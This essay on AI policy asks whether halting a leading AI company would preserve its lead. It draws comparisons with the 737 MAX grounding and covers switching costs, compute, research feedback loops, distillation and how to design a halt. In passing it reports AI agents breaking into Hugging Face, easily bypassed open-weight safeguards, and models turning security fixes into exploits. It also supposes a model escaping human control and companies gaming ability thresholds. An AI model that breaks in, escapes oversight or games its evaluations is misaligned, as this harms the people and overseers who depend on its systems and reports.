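A factor of 47 also does not represent a fixed gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is also clearest on tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). After 20 months, a rival could therefore be far ahead at programming but only modestly ahead at work that needs judgement.

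So a factor of 47 is too precise, but even a factor of 12 has no equivalent in the MAX case. Boeing returned with a repaired version of a competitive aircraft, while an AI company that returned after 20 months with the model it had when it stopped would have very little to sell.

### Customers can leave quickly, but computing is scarce

Switching suppliers is much easier for AI customers than for airlines. A business that uses AI through another company's servers can sometimes switch by changing a few lines of code, though it should test the new model first. For many jobs the replacement is good enough. Mozilla judged that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks of under eight hours, and found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

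Some customers care more about a model's ability than its price. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, observed that many people still pay for the most capable model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. These customers would probably leave a halted leader once a rival passed it. They would also come back if it regained the lead, since little ties them to the rival.

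AI is therefore nearly the reverse of aviation, where high switching costs mean that customers rarely change suppliers but tend to stay with the new one when they do. An AI leader could lose customers within weeks and win them back almost as fast. Anthropic's share of spending in June and July 2026 may be an example. Low switching costs help the halted leader only if it still has a competitive model when the halt ends.

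The aircraft comparison seems to hold better for supply. A company can copy a model at almost no cost, but every answer the model gives uses computing power, which AI companies are short of. A rival with no spare chips would have to turn customers away or raise prices, options Airbus also had in 2019.

Unlike Airbus, an AI company can serve more customers by taking capacity from its own research. Suppose a rival uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. To serve 40% more customers, it could raise the customer share to 70% and cut research to 30%. If research slows in proportion, s falls to 0.6, and the rival needs five months instead of three to close a three-month gap. In practice it would drop its least useful experiments first, so the loss would be smaller. But at least until the extra revenue pays for more chips, taking the leader's customers leaves a rival with fewer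 chips for overtaking the leader's models.

Supply is less constrained in AI than in aviation for two other reasons. A data centre that runs one company's models can often run another's, so a cloud provider could rent a halted firm's unused capacity to its rivals, whereas Boeing's factories could not build A320s. Customers can also run open-weight models on their own machines without waiting for the developer to add capacity.

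### Whether a lead feeds on itself

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, whereas aircraft aren't used to design their successors. If this feedback is strong, halting an AI company could have effects that were never seen when aircraft were grounded.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much of its internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

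Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, offers a more cautious reading by splitting the loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the report greatly strengthens the case for the first step and slightly strengthens the case for the third. The second step is doubtful because experiments need computing as well as labour. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. He considers runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

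Even strong feedback would not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months, but it would widen the difference in ability. If two companies follow the same path and one started three months later, the later company stays three months behind however fast progress becomes. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means the leader can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would mean tasks 3.2 times as long.

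The lead in months would grow only if the companies' feedback loops differed, for instance because the leader kept its best model to itself or could afford many more chips. That is possible, but OpenAI and Google have similar models and plenty of money, so a few months' lead probably doesn't give any company a much stronger feedback loop yet.

A halted leader loses more progress each week when AI speeds up AI research. Six weeks of lost progress amounts to a factor of 1.3 in task length at the current pace and 1.7 at double that pace. A rival that overtook the leader during a halt would also have the better research assistant when the halt ended, which might make its gains last longer than low switching costs suggest. The Comet comparison understates this advantage, because the 707 did not speed up Boeing's engineers.

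An order that only stopped sales would leave this loop running inside the halted company. To stop the loop, a government would have to restrict internal use as well.

### Followers who learn from the leader

Rivals may also slow down when the leader does. Developers can improve a model cheaply through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies rely on American models for this, taking the leader's model off the market would remove some of their training data, and s would fall below 1.

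There is some evidence that they do. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing cyber exploits. A developer can copy a stronger model's ordinary answers more easily than abilities it rarely shows to the public. Ahmed listed a crackdown on distillation, export controls and the state of China's own chips among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. In a reply to StanislavKrym, RogerDearnaley also thought tougher measures by Anthropic and OpenAI had started to slow Chinese companies.

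Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could learn from its methods too. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons for secrecy, but hiding the details would be odd if rivals had nothing to gain from them.

It is harder to say how much this would protect a halted leader. Followers could learn from the next-best American model, which is only a few months behind, so they would run out of leading models to learn from only if every leading company stopped releasing them. The leader's nearest rivals matter most, and there is less reason to think that OpenAI or Google would slow down much without Anthropic's models, or Anthropic without theirs.

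If followers depended completely on one leader, halting it would let them catch up with its last released model, but they would then stall, so the halt would produce a tie rather than hand the lead to a rival. Mozilla describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", which fits this account but would also be seen if followers were doing their own research a few months late.

### A hazard that rivals share

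Grounding the MAX removed a specific fault from the sky. The A320neo did not have the software that caused the crashes, so passengers who flew on it instead were safer from that fault. The case against grounding an AI leader is that its rivals have no such advantage. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The hazard comes from what the leader's model can do, not from a mistake peculiar to the leader.
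2. Rivals' models have the same hazard, or soon will.
3. During the halt, rivals take on the work that the leader would have done.
4. Nobody uses the time gained to become safer.
5. So the halt moves the risk without lowering it.

Some AI hazards are general, while others are specific to one company. Skill at hacking comes with general ability, so any sufficiently advanced model will have it. A badly configured test environment or poor protection against theft is a problem at one company, and stopping that company would work much like grounding one manufacturer's aircraft.

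Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that even the organisational faults are shared. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind the 737 MAX, the space shuttle Challenger and the Three Mile Island reactor. In all three cases they find four faults that they also see at the leading AI companies: pressure to deliver, a habit of treating past luck as proof of safety, warnings that did not reach the people in charge, and overseers who had grown too close to the industry.

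Barkett and colleagues' own aircraft case is a reason for caution, though, because it shows that companies can share a pressure without sharing the fault it produces. Airbus faced commercial pressure from the same contest, yet it did not put the MAX's flaw into the A320neo. The researchers also acknowledge that their cases show how such drift works, not how often it ends in disaster.

**Whether rivals have it too.** This premise is probably true of the American leaders, or will be within two or three months. It is only partly true so far of open-weight models, which are 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity but can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

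Open models also have worse safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found these safeguards easy to bypass, because nobody controls access to the models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the opposing view of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

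Aviation has no equivalent of an open-weight release. A regulator can find every MAX on its register and order it repaired before it flies. UK AISI calls the risk from a dangerous open-weight model "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can recall the copies. If halting the leader put an open-weight developer ahead, a later halt on that developer could not recall the models it had already released.

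The effect of halting one AI company depends on whether rivals take over its work. Suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one incident is 18.5%. If a government stops one company for the year and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 14.3%. If one rival takes on the halted company's work and its own risk doubles to 10%, the chance is 18.8%. The halt then doesn't reduce the overall risk, and it increases it if the rival is more careless than the halted company.

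The June 2026 order suggests that the first result is closer for a short halt, since many customers kept paying Anthropic. In a long halt, with low switching costs, more of the work would presumably move to rivals. Some hazards don't depend on how many customers a company has. If one sufficiently capable model could escape human control, the risk would depend only on whether somebody builds such a model.

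The weakest premise is that anyone will use the time a halt provides. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses in computer systems, using the best closed models, before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A halt on the leader's next model can lengthen that period slightly. But an order that takes the leader's current model off the market also takes it away from defenders, as the June order did.

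The argument therefore succeeds against a long halt on one company over something any advanced model can do. It is much weaker against a short halt over a fault that only one company has. Officials may not know which kind of problem they face when they act. The FAA didn't know in March 2019 either, but it could ground a whole fleet without a less regulated aircraft taking its place.

### What follows for the design of a halt

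A complete halt on one company preserves its lead only if the halt is shorter than g/s, which is about three months against a nearby American rival. Within that limit, a government could reasonably stop one company for that company's own fault and wait for a repair. A longer halt needs some restraint on the rivals. The order should also have a review date, because nobody knows how long it takes to repair a dangerous ability, and the first estimate for the Comet was four to six months.

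Postponing one training run by six weeks gains only days, because the rest of the research continues, but a short delay that applies to every improvement can gain months. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60–90 days before a new model helps with AI research would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, if the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. The wait would slow each round of the feedback loop in which better models speed up AI research.

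An order could stop each company when its model reaches a certain level of ability, instead of naming the leader. If the leader reached that level in month 0 and a rival in month 3, and each had to stop for 20 months, the leader could resume in month 20 and the rival in month 23.

| | Halt on the leader only | Same halt for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Rival reaches the threshold | month 3 | month 3 |
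| Someone first goes past it | month 3 | month 20 |
| Leader resumes | month 20 | month 20 |
| Rival resumes | never stopped | month 23 |
| Leader's position afterwards | 17 months behind | 3 months ahead |

The lead is the same after the halt as before it, however long the halt lasts, and the dangerous ability arrives 17 months later. This is also closer to how aviation rules work, since an unsafe condition would ground an Airbus as readily as a Boeing.

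The threshold is hard to measure. Companies would have an incentive to keep a model's test results just below it, and the unreleased models matter most. Lifland's group is less keen than Amodei on thresholds of this kind and prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Officials can probably count chips more reliably than they can judge danger, but a cap on computing applies equally to safe and dangerous projects.

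Fairness to the leader also conflicts with safety. If the leader finds a repair in month 20 and publishes it, the rival could adopt it immediately and resume at the same time, erasing the three-month lead. Like de Havilland, the leader would have borne the losses behind a lesson that others could use without them. Sharing the repair is still plainly better for the public.

Barkett and colleagues recommend independent investigators modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings on air accidents in full. AI investigators would need the power to publish what went wrong even if the company objected. They would also need a way to withhold details that would only help competitors build stronger models, but METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that those details are hard to separate from an account of what went wrong.

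A milder rule would let rivals catch up with the halted company's last model during the halt but not go past it. The halted company's lead afterward would be the larger of g − s·h and zero, so at worst it would be tied. That should make a company less reluctant to report its own problems.

No American rule of either kind would bind Chinese developers, but a government could try to slow them. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills for restraining China while American companies slow down: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Chip restrictions affect dozens of developers at once, which orders against single companies could not do. But for a nine-month lead to survive a 20-month halt, the fastest Chinese developer would have to be held to less than half its current pace throughout. The current controls may have slowed Chinese companies somewhat, but nobody has shown an effect of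 that size, so a halt much longer than nine months would depend on an agreement with China.
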